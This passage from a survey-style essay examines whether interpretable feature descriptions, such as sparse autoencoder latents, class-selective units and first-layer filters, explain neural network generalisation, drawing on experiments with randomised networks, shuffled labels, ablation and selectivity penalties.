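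Under the first suggestion, a label can be accurate without being evidence of learning. One latent in a re-randomised Pythia-6.9b is most active on the word "tasks". It will presumably respond to "tasks" in new passages too, because the word enters the network as the same vector every time. So the latent generalises, even though the network is very bad at predicting the next word. Pointing to latents like this one therefore can't explain the trained model's success.

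### Randomising the dictionary instead of the network

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept a trained network and randomised parts of the autoencoder, to test whether good scores are evidence that the autoencoder has found the network's own features. Heap and colleagues instead randomised the network and trained the autoencoder as usual, to test whether good labels are evidence that a network has learned. These are separate questions, because an autoencoder could easily miss the features of a network that has learned a great deal.

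They began with artificial activations, whose true features they knew. These features were 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space, and each activation vector was the sum of about 20 of them with random strengths. They then trained four types of autoencoder, giving each the correct dictionary size and number of active latents. In the more realistic of two settings, where some features were much more common than others, all four types reached an explained variance of about 71%, meaning their squared error was about 29% of what they would get by always guessing the average activation. But three of them recovered only 7–9% of the true features, almost exclusively the most common ones. The fourth, TopK, recovered 43%.

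When all the features were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% of them, which shows that the features were recoverable. The other three recovered almost none, yet they still explained about 67% of the variance, a respectable score on the usual measure of reconstruction.

For real activations nobody has a list of true features, so Korznikov and colleagues compared trained autoencoders with partly random ones. An autoencoder's encoder determines when each latent is active, and its decoder holds the direction that each latent contributes to the reconstruction. They tried three restrictions:

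- **Frozen decoder:** the directions are random and never change.
- **Soft-frozen decoder:** the directions start out random and can move, but must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their starting values.
- **Frozen encoder:** the patterns to which the latents respond are random, and only the activation thresholds and the decoder learn.

The main experiments used layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, a language model from Google, and dictionaries of 73,728 latents. The measure of interpretability was again an auto-interpretability score, this time a simple accuracy. The probing test measured how well a single latent could sort texts by properties such as sentiment or language. The editing test swapped latents between inputs, for example from "Tokyo" to "Paris", to make the model place Paris in Japan but still say that its inhabitants speak French.

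In the paper's main comparison, the restricted autoencoders score 0.87 on interpretability against 0.90 for fully trained ones, 0.69 against 0.72 on probing, and 0.73 against 0.72 on editing, but these figures come from different restrictions. The table shows results for one type of autoencoder, BatchTopK.

| Autoencoder | Explained variance | Probing | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
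| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

No restricted version does as well as the fully trained autoencoders on every measure. Korznikov and colleagues also ran significance tests across two models and three layers. The fully trained autoencoders did significantly better in all 30 comparisons of explained variance, in 21 of 30 on probing and in 20 of 30 on editing. The paper's word "match" therefore slightly overstates the results, although many of the gaps are small.

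The restricted autoencoders are also less random than their names suggest. A soft-frozen direction at the limit of its range has the form $0.8r + 0.6f$, where $r$ is its random starting direction and $f$ is any perpendicular direction that training selects, so 36% of its squared length is learned. A stricter limit of 0.95 reduces the learned share to about 10%, yet the probing score fell only from 0.66 to 0.64 and the editing score from 0.73 to 0.68. The learned part therefore can't account for most of either score.

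The trained encoder might explain why both versions with a restricted decoder scored much better than the version with a frozen encoder. A label describes when a latent is active, and the encoder determines this, so freezing the encoder is the harder test for labels. Only about 30% of the frozen encoder's latents had interpretability scores above 0.7, on a test where guessing gives 0.5.

Dictionary size may also help, because among tens of thousands of latents, some will correlate with almost any concept by chance, as Korznikov and colleagues point out. The editing test trains a mask to select which latents to swap, and this training can search for a useful combination of poor directions. Editing can only work because Gemma has learned where Paris is, so a good score is evidence of knowledge in the network even when the dictionary is mostly random. It is much weaker evidence that each dictionary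 entry corresponds to something the network uses.

The probing and editing tests belong to a benchmark suite called SAEBench. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) finds that some of the suite's metrics get worse as an autoencoder trains, which is another reason to be wary of the tests' scores.

### Measures that do separate trained from random networks

Heap and colleagues acknowledge that in earlier work on one-layer transformers, trained models got better auto-interpretability scores than random ones. The random model had many latents for single tokens, such as "span" and "nature", and the researchers could make little sense of the rest. Heap and colleagues see this result as consistent with their own, in which the gap between trained and random models was wider for small models. They speculate that latents in larger dictionaries are more specific and therefore easier to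 label.

Board games provide a clearer contrast. Karvonen, Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability*, studied language models trained on transcripts of chess and Othello games. The transcripts list the moves but never show the board. Karvonen and colleagues wrote down a set $G$ of board properties in advance, such as "there is a knight on f3", and looked for the latent that best detected each one. Their coverage score is the average result:

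$$\text{coverage} = \frac{1}{|G|}\sum_{g \in G} \max_{i,\,t} F_1(i, t; g)$$

Here $i$ is a latent, $t$ is the activation level above which it counts as "on", and $F_1$ is a standard measure that is high only if the latent detects most cases of the property with few false positives. Heap and colleagues report that autoencoders extracted considerably more meaningful structure from the trained chess model than from a random one.

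Heap and colleagues attribute this to the data. A rare word usually marks a rare concept, so sparsity and meaning go together in language, whereas a useful chess concept such as a fork need not be rare. A single token also can't determine most of these properties. The move "Nf3" puts a knight on f3, but whether it is still there ten moves later depends on the rest of the game, and a random network hasn't been trained to keep track. The scoring differs too, because an auto-interpretability label can describe whatever the latent does, while Karvonen and colleagues fixed their descriptions before looking. The drawback, as they note, is that the score depends on the researchers' preconceptions about which properties matter.

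Researchers have since looked for measures that distinguish trained from random networks on ordinary text. *The Signs Were Always There* (2026) searches for features in the raw dimensions of a model's activations, without an autoencoder. In random versions of two models, Qwen 3.5-4B and Gemma 3-4B, none of 175 candidate features reached the paper's threshold for discovery, and in a random Mistral 7B only 11 did. An unsupervised search of the random Mistral found only one "feature", which responded to tokens including "widely", "itched" and "installed".

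In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) tested whether latents reappear when an autoencoder is retrained. They trained 96 autoencoders on the same activations from GPT-2, an older language model, changing only the autoencoders' random starting weights. They counted a latent as stable if at least 95% of the other autoencoders had a latent pointing in nearly the same direction (a cosine similarity of 0.7 or more). About 52% of latents were stable and 10% were unstable, meaning they reappeared in at most 5% of the others. With a randomly initialised GPT-2, the stable share fell sharply and unstable latents dominated, even though their labels could still score highly.

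Stable latents also seem to matter more than unstable ones in the trained network. Removing stable latents damaged GPT-2's next-word predictions far more than removing four times as many unstable ones. Of the labels for unstable latents, 39% mentioned substrings, compared with 11% for stable ones. But the share of latents that are stable also depends on the type of autoencoder. With an older design, 76–81% were stable, although it reconstructed the activations less well. A stability figure therefore means little unless it is compared with the figure for a random network using the same type of autoencoder.

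The geometry of the dictionary may be another clue. *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* (2026) compares autoencoders for a trained and a random copy of SmolLM2-135M, a small language model. It uses leverage, a statistical measure of how little a direction overlaps with the others in the dictionary. In this single pair of models, leverage was more uneven for the trained model in all ten layers, and close to the theoretical minimum of unevenness for the random one.

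All of these measures concern what a layer contains. *Jacobian Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) studies the computation between latents, by training autoencoders on both the input and the output of a part of the network. The Jacobian is a table of how much each output latent changes when each input latent changes slightly. If most of its entries are close to zero, each output latent depends on only a few input latents, and researchers have some hope of describing how the network computes it. The Jacobians were always sparser for trained transformers than for re-randomised ones. The difference was modest with ordinary autoencoders, but training the autoencoders to make the Jacobian sparse increased sparsity much more for the trained transformers than for the re-randomised ones.

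## Networks trained on shuffled labels

A network trained on shuffled labels, unlike one with random weights, learns to match its training images to those labels. The architecture, images and training procedure are the same as for true labels. But the network does no better than chance on new images, because random labels contain no pattern that carries over to them.

### Fitting labels that mean nothing

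Zhang, Bengio and colleagues made this control famous in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016). They used CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 small training photographs in 10 classes, and ImageNet, which has about 1.28 million in 1,000 classes. In one condition they replaced every training label with a random class. Each random label stayed fixed throughout training, so a network could memorise it. They kept the learning rate and other settings the same as for true labels. The table gives the networks' accuracies without weight decay or any other regularisation, which is intended to discourage memorisation.

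| Network | Dataset | True labels: training | True labels: test | Random labels: training | Random labels: test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception | CIFAR-10 | 100% | 85.75% | 100% | 9.78% |
| Small AlexNet | CIFAR-10 | 100% | 76.07% | 99.82% | 9.86% |
| Fully connected, three hidden layers | CIFAR-10 | 100% | 52.39% | 100% | 10.48% |
| Inception V3 | ImageNet | 99.53% | 59.80% | 95.20% | 0.11% |

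Guessing would score 10% on CIFAR-10 and 0.1% on ImageNet. Fitting the random labels took longer than fitting the true ones, but only by a small constant factor.

These results were a problem for a standard explanation of generalisation, which is that a model does well on new data because it is too limited to fit just anything. Learning theory expresses this limit with measures of capacity such as the Rademacher complexity. For a set $\mathcal{H}$ of functions that a model can compute and training inputs $x_1, \dots, x_n$, it is

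$$R(\mathcal{H}) = \text{average over } s \text{ of } \max_{h \in \mathcal{H}} \frac{s_1 h(x_1) + \dots + s_n h(x_n)}{n}$$

where each $s_i$ is $+1$ or $-1$ by the toss of a coin. The formula measures how well the best function in the set can match random labels. A low value guarantees a small gap between training and test performance. But the experiments suggest that the value for these networks is close to its maximum of 1, where the guarantee is empty. The value is also the same whichever labels the network is then trained on, since it depends only on the architecture and the images. So it can't account for a difference of 76 percentage points in test accuracy.

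Regularisation doesn't explain why the network generalises. The small Inception network reached 89.05% accuracy on the CIFAR-10 test set with weight decay and random cropping of the images, and still 85.75% without either.

Zhang and colleagues also proved that a small network can memorise any labels at all, and their construction is a useful test case for feature descriptions. Take $n$ different images with $d$ pixel values each. Choose a direction $a$ along which no two images have the same position, and number the images in order of position. Then place a threshold $b_j$ just before each image $j$, and let the network compute

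$$c(z) = \sum_{j=1}^n w_j \max(0,\ a \cdot z - b_j)$$

Unit $j$ is on for image $j$ and every later image, and off for every earlier one. We can therefore set $w_1$ to get the first image right, then set $w_2$ to correct the second without disturbing the first, and so on to the end. The network needs only $2n + d$ weights. Each of its hidden units has a short and exact description ("on for images beyond $b_j$ in direction $a$"), and switching a unit off affects only the images that the description names. With random labels, the network is nevertheless useless on new images. (Nobody would get this network from ordinary training, so it shows only that an accurate account of the units is compatible with pure memorisation.)

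### How training on random labels differs

The fact that networks can memorise shuffled labels doesn't show that they also memorise when the labels are true. In *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks*, Arpit, Jastrzębski and colleagues (2017) compared how networks train on real data and on noise. In one experiment, they trained a network for a single pass through the data from 100 random starts and recorded how often it misclassified each of 1,000 examples. With real data, it got many examples consistently right and others consistently wrong, as we would expect if some examples fit a shared pattern and others don't. When noise replaced the images or the labels, the examples differed much less in difficulty.

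They also measured how complicated the learned function is. An image $x$ is critical if a barely visible change to it, at most $r$ in any pixel, changes the class that the network predicts:

$$\text{there is an } \hat{x} \text{ with } \max_i |x_i - \hat{x}_i| \le r \text{ and a different predicted class}$$

On the same kind of images, networks trained on noise had a much higher share of critical images, meaning images close to a decision boundary, than networks trained on real data. When only some of the labels were random, accuracy on held-out images peaked before the network had fitted its training set, then fell as the network fitted the noise. Arpit and colleagues conclude that networks learn simple, general patterns first and then memorise the rest.

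This fits the toy problem with six inputs, where the network came to rely on a shared input because all four training examples pushed that input's weight in the same direction. In Chatterjee and Zielinski's "random" version of the problem, the shared input is always zero, and training produces the lookup table, which gives the test example the answer $0$. Something similar may happen in image classifiers. In *Neural Network Memorization Dissection*, Gu and Tresp (2019) found that training on random labels began with a slow "hunting" stage in which the gradients were small. They suggest that similar-looking images with different labels push the weights in conflicting directions, so the pushes partly cancel.

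None of these differences appears in a feature description, because they concern the course of training and the shape of the function. In the first layer, the units of the finished networks differ surprisingly little.

### Orderly filters from random labels

Networks trained on random labels still learn some structure. Arpit and colleagues found that examples with random labels varied in difficulty by more than chance would predict, which they took as a sign that the network uses some shared patterns in the images. Their pictures of first-layer filters, the grids of weights that units apply to each small patch of an image, supported this. Maennel, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues (2020), in *What Do Neural Networks Learn When Trained With Random Labels?*, worked out where such structure comes from.

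Consider all the small patches in a set of images. A patch of 3 by 3 pixels in three colours is a list of 27 numbers, and the covariance matrix $\Sigma_x$ records how these numbers vary together. Its eigenvectors $v_1, v_2, \dots$ are the principal components, the patterns along which patches vary independently. Neighbouring pixels in photographs tend to be alike, so the strongest components are smooth patterns such as a gradual change from light to dark. Maennel and colleagues proved that after training on random labels, the covariance $\Sigma_w$ of the first-layer weights has these same patterns as its eigenvectors. The theorem assumes inputs from a Gaussian distribution centred on zero, and starting weights with no preferred direction. The proof rests on symmetry, and for a single component $v_i$ it goes as follows:

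1. Reverse every input along $v_i$, so that its component in that direction changes sign. The reversed inputs are exactly as probable as the originals.
2. Reverse the starting weights in the same way. They too are as probable as before.
3. Leave the labels alone. Because they are random, they go with the reversed inputs as well as with the originals.
4. Every first-layer sum $w \cdot x$ is unchanged, since both of its factors have been reversed. Training therefore runs exactly as before and ends at the reversed version of the original weights.

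So a trained weight vector $w$ and its reversed version are equally probable. If $w_i$ and $w_j$ are its components along two different patterns, reversing one of them changes the sign of their product, which gives

$$\mathbb{E}[w_i w_j] = -\mathbb{E}[w_i w_j] = 0$$

The weights therefore vary independently along the same patterns as the data. Only step 3 needs random labels. The argument fails for true labels because a reversed picture of a cat may not be a picture of a cat. Maennel and colleagues still found the same alignment with true labels in practice. Their explanation is that a tiny patch carries almost no information about the label of the whole image.

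The alignment is less impressive than it sounds, because untrained weights satisfy it too. They vary equally in every direction, so any set of perpendicular patterns will serve as their eigenvectors. What training changes is how much the weights vary along each pattern. If $\sigma_i$ is the standard deviation of the data along $v_i$, the corresponding figure for the weights is

$$f(\sigma_i) = \sqrt{v_i^\top \Sigma_w v_i}$$

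On CIFAR-10, $f$ rises and then falls as $\sigma_i$ grows, with a similar shape for random and true labels. The filters therefore emphasise much the same patterns whether the labels are random or true. The actual patches are not Gaussian, but the weights stayed close to alignment throughout training.

Orderly early filters are therefore poor evidence that a network generalises. They may reflect only the statistics of the images, which are the same whether the labels are true or shuffled. The filters could still be useful to a network that generalises, and the next experiments suggest that they are.

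### When pre-training on random labels helps

Maennel and colleagues trained networks on randomly labelled images, replaced the final layer, and continued training on different images from the same dataset, with either true labels or new random ones. They compared the result with training from scratch. Training tends to enlarge a network's weights, which can itself speed up later learning, so they usually scaled the weights back to their original size before continuing.

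In one CIFAR-10 experiment, VGG16 (a 16-layer image classifier, here without two of its usual layers) first learned random labels for 20,000 images and then trained on 25,000 new images. When the random labels came from 5 classes, the network trained faster in the second stage than it did from scratch. When they came from 50 classes and the starting weights were larger, it trained more slowly. In both cases, though, the final test accuracy on true labels was lower than without the pre-training.

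Pre-training on random labels very often sped up later training, and rarely slowed it down, across about 1,900 networks trained on CIFAR-10 and 1,200 on ImageNet with varied settings. The ImageNet results depended heavily on the architecture. ResNet18 always trained faster, but it was the only architecture whose weights the researchers did not scale back, so its larger weights may explain part of the speedup. VGG16 trained faster in some ImageNet experiments and slower in others. In the experiments with the fewest images, only ResNet18 benefited.

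The harm seems to come from the later layers. In the CIFAR-10 network that trained more slowly, many units had become so specialised that few held-out images activated them, and activity dropped further as soon as the new task began. If a $\max(0, z)$ unit outputs zero for every input, it passes no gradient to its weights, so it can stay inactive permanently and leave the network with less capacity for the new task. Making the layers wider reduced the harm.

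To find the source of the speed-up from pre-training, Maennel and colleagues replaced the pre-trained filters of a simple network with new ones drawn at random from a Gaussian distribution with the same covariance. The new filters gave almost the whole speed-up, so a list of what each original filter detects would add little to an explanation of it.

They then stopped using random labels and calculated starting filters from the images alone, one layer at a time. After 100 training steps on true labels, a network with ordinary starting weights scored 31% on the CIFAR-10 test set, and one with three calculated layers scored 40%. After 1,000 steps the scores were 53% and 56%. The calculated layers did as well as three layers taken from a network trained on random labels.

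### What the later layers retain

Even the last hidden layer of a memorising network can contain much information about the true classes. In *Decoding Generalization from Memorization in Deep Neural Networks*, Ketha and Ramaswamy (2025) built a probe from a layer's activations on the training images. For each class, the probe finds the subspace that captures most of the variation in those activations, and it assigns a new image to the class whose subspace is at the smallest angle to the image's activations. When a network was trained with fully random labels on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, its accuracy on test images was at chance, while a probe on its last hidden layer reached 95%.

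But the researchers built this probe with the true labels, which the network was never trained on. MNIST is also an easy dataset. Zhang and colleagues got a test error of only 1.2% on it without a neural network, using a kernel method, which predicts from similarities between the images' raw pixels. A score of 95% may therefore mean only that the network preserved information already in the image. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes of photographs, the probe scored only 4%.

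In a harder test, the probe is built from the corrupted labels alone. When Ketha and Ramaswamy randomised each MNIST label with a probability of 80%, this probe scored over 80% on later layers, while the network scored 34%. The probe can do this because the true class still dominates each subspace. On average, about 28% of the images labelled "7" really are sevens, including some whose random label happened to be right, and only about 8% belong to each of the other digits. The network had the same labels, but it was trained to reproduce even the wrong ones.

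The features a network learns from random labels also depend on how it is trained. A network shown randomly cropped or otherwise altered copies of each image has to give all the copies the same label. *The Curious Case of Benign Memorization* (2022) finds that networks trained this way still fit the random labels, but their features become much better for recognising the true classes.

### How much a network's features change, and how useful they become

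Researchers who study feature learning usually mean something more abstract than units with names. They compare networks with kernel methods, which make predictions from features that never change. A kernel is a measure of similarity between two inputs, and it can always be written as a product of two lists of features:

$$K(x, x') = \Phi(x) \cdot \Phi(x')$$

A kernel method predicts the answer for a new input by adding up that input's similarities to the training inputs, with weights chosen to fit the training answers. Fixed features can work well. On CIFAR-10, Zhang and colleagues got a test error of 46% with a kernel on raw pixels, and 17% after passing the images through a convolutional network with 32,000 random filters.

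Every network has a matching kernel, the neural tangent kernel. Its features are the rates at which the untrained network's output changes with each weight. If training moves the weights $\theta$ only slightly from their starting values $\theta_0$, then

$$f_\theta(x) \approx f_{\theta_0}(x) + (\theta - \theta_0) \cdot \nabla_\theta f_{\theta_0}(x)$$

and the network behaves like this kernel method. When the weights move further, the features themselves change. Göring, London and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangling Feature Learning from Generalization in Neural Networks*, measure the benefit of that change by the feature-learning gap. For a training set of size $m$, it is the kernel method's test error minus the network's:

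$$\Delta_{\text{NT}}(m) = \mathcal{E}_{\text{kernel}}(m) - \mathcal{E}_{\text{network}}(m)$$

A large positive gap means that the network has learned better features than it started with. The paper calls this the quality of the features and distinguishes it from the strength of feature learning, which is how much the features have changed. If strength were a guide to quality, measures of strength should differ between networks trained on true labels and networks trained on shuffled ones.

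The main test case is a "staircase" function of 30 inputs, each $+1$ or $-1$. The function depends on only eight of these inputs. It is a sum of products, such as $z_7 + z_2z_7 + z_0z_2z_7$, whose terms can be ordered so that each adds at least one new input. With more than about 1,000 training examples, networks beat the matching kernel on this function by orders of magnitude.

The simplest measure of strength is how far the tangent kernel, which depends on the whole network, has moved from its starting point. This distance did not separate true from shuffled labels for a convolutional network on CIFAR-10. It did separate them on the staircase function, from about 3,000 examples, but the difference vanished when Göring and colleagues multiplied the network's output by 100, which had little effect on the test error. The CIFAR-10 result is weaker evidence than it looks because the kernel does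 about as well as the network until about 10,000 examples, so on smaller training sets there is little quality for the measure to detect.

A different kind of measure counts how many of the last hidden layer's main features are needed to account for 95% of the network's own output. It gave similar results for true and shuffled labels, both on CIFAR-10 and on the staircase function. But when Göring and colleagues replaced the network's output with the correct function, the measure followed the test error closely. That version requires knowing the right answer for inputs in general, which a description of the network doesn't include.

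The remaining family comes from work on superposition, the idea that a layer can store more features than it has units by letting their directions overlap. If $W_i$ is the weight vector for feature $i$ and $\hat{W}_i$ is the same vector scaled to length 1, the feature's dimensionality is

$$D_i = \frac{\lVert W_i \rVert^2}{\sum_j (\hat{W}_i \cdot W_j)^2}$$

$D_i$ is 1 for a feature that has its own direction and close to 0 for one that the network has not learned or whose direction is heavily shared. With 100 training examples of the staircase function, the distribution of $D_i$ did not differ significantly between the networks trained on true and shuffled labels. But neither network had learned the function (their test losses were 6.3 and 9.5), so the similarity is unsurprising.

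With 20,000 examples, the test loss was $2 \times 10^{-7}$ for true labels and 6.4 for shuffled ones. The distributions did differ here, but the paper describes the difference inconsistently. The main text says that true labels produce a sparse pattern in the network's first layer, with most values near zero, and that shuffled labels never do. A figure caption instead says that the pattern is sparse for shuffled labels and diffuse for true ones, and concludes that dimensionality in the final layer is a poor predictor of generalisation.

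The first layer is a partial exception to the claim that strength does not indicate quality, because the share of its features with a dimensionality of zero rises at around the training-set size where the network starts to beat the kernel. This does not happen in later layers. A likely reason is that the first layer's features are the 30 inputs themselves, and a network that has learned the function can ignore the 22 that don't matter. Göring and colleagues point out that researchers usually don't know which inputs matter, and that rescaling the output also shifts the distribution.

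The evidence for separating the strength of feature learning from its quality is therefore uneven, and the last-layer measure provides the clearest case. *Over-Alignment vs Over-Fitting* (2026) also supports the distinction, noting that in practice networks tend to generalise best when feature learning is of intermediate strength.

### Would the units have different names?

A defender of feature descriptions can reply that these measures are abstract statistics. Two layers could have changed by the same amount and have equally many important directions, even if one has units for wheels and wings and the other has no units that anyone could name. Grouping wheels together doesn't help a network fit random labels, so a description of its later layers might well differ from that of a network trained on true labels.

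Some evidence supports this reply. *Detecting Memorization in ReLU Networks* (2018) compressed the activations of image classifiers by approximating them as sums of a few non-negative parts. In deep layers, networks trained on fully random labels lost accuracy more readily under this compression than networks trained on true labels. A few parts therefore summarise the later layers of a memorising network less well, though these parts have no verbal descriptions.

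Gu and Tresp came closer to comparing visualised features. They trained four networks on CIFAR-10 with true labels and four with the same set of random labels. For each output class of one network, they synthesised images that activate it strongly, using an image generator to keep them realistic, and checked whether the other networks assigned those images to the same class. The networks trained on true labels agreed almost perfectly, even though they differed in starting weights, size and architecture. The networks trained on random labels disagreed, even when only their starting weights differed. *Semantic Space Search Trajectory Networks* (2026) reports a related contrast across 20 training runs, which converge with true labels and stay separate with shuffled ones.

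This disagreement is partly just the failure to generalise, because the synthesised images are new inputs and networks that have only memorised their training data share no rule for classifying them. The experiment also examines only output classes and no hidden units. Ablation experiments on memorising networks measure how much the output depends on a unit, but they don't show what the unit responds to.

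No published study seems to compare descriptions of the hidden units in a network trained on fully shuffled labels with descriptions of those in a matching network trained on true labels. Such a study would be fairly cheap. People who don't know which network a unit came from could describe units from every layer of both networks, and other people could test the descriptions on new images. If the descriptions for later layers were equally accurate and equally varied in both networks, they would fail to explain generalisation. If units could be accurately described as detecting object parts only in the network trained on true labels, the descriptions would at least identify a difference that an explanation could use.

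## Units that respond to a single class or concept

A unit that responds to one class, such as cats, is the easiest kind to name. Researchers have removed such units from trained networks and have also trained networks without them. If the names of these units explain why a network generalises, both changes should reduce accuracy on new images.

### The cat neuron

Le, Ranzato and colleagues (2011), in *Building High-level Features Using Large Scale Unsupervised Learning*, trained a nine-layer autoencoder on unlabelled frames from 10 million YouTube videos. They then searched the network for the unit that best separated cat faces from other images, using a test set of 10,000 cat faces and 18,409 other pictures. For each unit they tried 20 thresholds and kept the most accurate. The best unit classified 74.8% of the pictures correctly and became known as the "cat neuron".

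Always answering "no cat" would score 64.8%, so the unit was wrong on about a quarter of the pictures, compared with about a third for the constant answer. Choosing the best of many units and thresholds also raises the score, even in an untrained network. But when Le and colleagues ran the same search on the network with random weights, the best unit scored only 66.0%, so most of the improvement over the constant answer came from training.

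They also found a unit for human faces, which scored 81.7%. When they retrained the network without the images in which a face detector had found a face, the best unit scored only 72.5%, no better than a simple linear filter. The face unit therefore depended on faces in the training data.

These controls show where the units came from, but not whether the network used them. Le and colleagues later trained the network to recognise about 22,000 categories of object, and it reached 15.8% accuracy, compared with 13.6% for a network that started from random weights. But the two networks differed in all their starting weights, so the cat neuron may have contributed nothing to the improvement.

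### Matching units to concepts

Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, automated the search for such units. They assembled a set of images in which labels mark where each of 1,197 concepts appears, usually pixel by pixel. The concepts include colours, textures, materials, parts, objects and scenes. For each unit $k$, they set a threshold that its activation exceeds at only 0.5% of positions across all the images. If $M_k$ is the set of pixels where the unit is above its threshold, and $L_c$ is the set of pixels that show concept $c$, the match between them is the "intersection over union":

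$$\text{IoU}_{k,c} = \frac{|M_k \cap L_c|}{|M_k \cup L_c|}$$

A unit counts as a detector for its best-matching concept if this score exceeds 0.04. This threshold is lenient, because two regions of equal size reach it by sharing about 8% of their area, but it is well above chance for a rare concept. If the unit and the concept were unrelated and each covered 0.5% of the pixels, the score would be about 0.0025. Bau and colleagues report that other thresholds change the number of detectors but not the ranking of networks.

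Their most important experiment used AlexNet, an early image classifier, which they had trained to recognise types of scene. They took the 256 units of its last convolutional layer and applied a random rotation $Q$, so that each new unit was a mixture of all the old ones. The number of distinct concepts with a detector fell by 80%. But the rotation need not affect the network's answers. If $f(x)$ is the layer's output and $g$ is the rest of the network, the later layers can simply undo the rotation:

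$$g'(r) = g(Q^\top r), \quad \text{so} \quad g'(Qf(x)) = g(f(x))$$

The rotated network classifies every possible image the same way as the original, so it generalises exactly as well, even though its individual units match only a fifth as many concepts. Zhou, Bau and colleagues (2017), in *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection*, also retrained the later layers from scratch, without supplying the inverse rotation. Accuracy was 51.7% with the rotated layer and 51.9% with the original.

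The experiment does give the names some support. Random directions match far fewer concepts than the units do, so training must have aligned the units with concepts. In a similar AlexNet, detectors for objects and parts began to appear only after about 10,000 training steps, so they weren't present in the random starting weights. The names describe an effect of training, but the network's accuracy doesn't depend on having nameable units.

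Networks with more detectors were also not always more accurate in less artificial comparisons. Adding batch normalisation, which rescales each layer's activations during training, raised AlexNet's accuracy from 50.0% to 50.5% but seemed to reduce the number of detectors significantly. A version with three times as many units in its last convolutional layer and no fully connected layers after it had many more detectors but was 0.5 percentage points less accurate.

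Bau and colleagues found that networks with more object detectors tended to provide better features for a new task, recognising human actions in photographs. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018) point out in *On the Importance of Single Directions for Generalization* that these networks also differed in depth and number of units, which could account for the correlation.

### Measuring class selectivity

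Morcos and colleagues used a simpler measure that needs only the class of each image. For each unit, they calculated the average activation on test images of each class. If $\mu_{\max}$ is the highest of these averages and $\mu_{-\max}$ is the average over all the other classes, then

$$\text{selectivity} = \frac{\mu_{\max} - \mu_{-\max}}{\mu_{\max} + \mu_{-\max}}$$

The selectivity index is 0 for a unit with the same average activation on every class and 1 for a unit that is active on only one class. A unit with an average activation of 3 on buses and 1 on everything else has a selectivity of 0.5.

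Selectivity scores based on average activity can be misleading. A unit that is active on only 10% of buses, and never on anything else, still gets a perfect score of 1. In *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs*, Gale, Martin and colleagues (2020) compared several measures of selectivity in AlexNet, using more than 700,000 photographs that the network had classified correctly. Its most selective units missed many images of their own class, responded to many images of other classes, or both. Units that Network Dissection had labelled as object detectors in two later networks, VGG-16 and GoogLeNet, had the same faults.

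Gale and colleagues conclude that such networks do not learn object detectors in their hidden layers. That conclusion depends partly on what counts as an object. ImageNet treats breeds of dog as separate classes, so a unit that responded to all dogs would give false alarms when tested as a detector of any one breed. Still, calling a unit a "bus detector" implies that it finds most buses and ignores most other things, and a high selectivity index is not enough to show that.

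### Removing selective units

To find out what distinguishes networks that generalise from networks that memorise, Morcos and colleagues trained image classifiers on data with varying proportions of shuffled labels, then ablated more and more units in random order. The networks that had memorised shuffled labels lost accuracy on their training images faster than those trained on true labels. They proposed that memorising uses more of a network's capacity, so ablating a random unit is more likely to remove something its predictions depend on.

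The pattern also appeared without shuffled labels. Among 200 networks trained on the true CIFAR-10 labels, the five that generalised best withstood ablation better than the five that generalised worst. Across another 192 networks with varied training settings, the rank correlation between robustness to ablation and test accuracy was 0.914. So a network's dependence on single units helps to distinguish good generalisers from bad ones, but a researcher can measure this dependence without describing what any unit responds to.

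Names become relevant when we ask which units matter. Morcos and colleagues ablated units one at a time in networks trained on true labels, and compared the damage to test performance with each unit's selectivity. In a small network for handwritten digits, the rank correlation was 0.095, or almost nothing. In the CIFAR-10 networks it was −0.428, meaning that the more selective units tended to matter less. Most of this negative correlation came from the early layers, and in later layers there was no relationship. (Pooling the layers may also exaggerate it, because early units are both less selective and more damaging to remove.)

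Morcos and colleagues suggest that highly selective units may even be harmful, and that methods focusing on them may be misleading. They measured selectivity only for classes, and say that measuring selectivity for features might give different results.

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, replied that average accuracy is the wrong thing to measure. They studied an AlexNet that sorts photographs into 365 types of scene. Removing a unit that responds to beds lowered overall accuracy only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy fell by 23 percentage points on youth hostels and by 15 on bedrooms. Each class is such a small part of the average that a fall of 23 points in one of them lowers it by only about 0.06 points.

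Many units were like the bed unit. Removing a unit that responds to waterfalls lowered accuracy on waterfall pictures by 50 points. For more than half of the units in the last convolutional layer, removing the unit lowered accuracy on at least one class by more than 10 points. Zhou and colleagues confirmed that a unit's selectivity is a poor guide to how much removing it lowers overall accuracy, but found that it is a good guide to the largest drop in any single class.

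They measured all of this on images the network had not trained on. The name "bed" therefore passes a fairly demanding test, because it predicts which new images the network will get wrong without the unit. So the name is part of a good account of how this network recognises new bedrooms.

### Training networks to be less selective

Ablation can't show whether a network needed to learn selective units. The rest of a trained network has adapted to having a bed unit, but it might have learned another way to recognise bedrooms if that unit had never existed. Ablation can also make an important property look unimportant when the network has redundant units.

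Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity Considered Harmful*, avoided both problems by controlling selectivity during training. They added a term to the loss function:

$$\text{loss} = \text{classification loss} - \alpha \times \text{mean selectivity}$$

A negative $\alpha$ penalises selective units and a positive $\alpha$ rewards them. The output layer was exempt, because a classifier's outputs have to be selective. The table shows results for ResNet18, an 18-layer image classifier, on the Tiny ImageNet dataset.

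| Training | Mean selectivity | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ($\alpha = 0$) | 0.35 | 51.57% |
| Penalty ($\alpha = -1$) | 0.22 | 53.60% |
| Stronger penalty ($\alpha = -3$) | 0.12 | Not significantly different from ordinary training |

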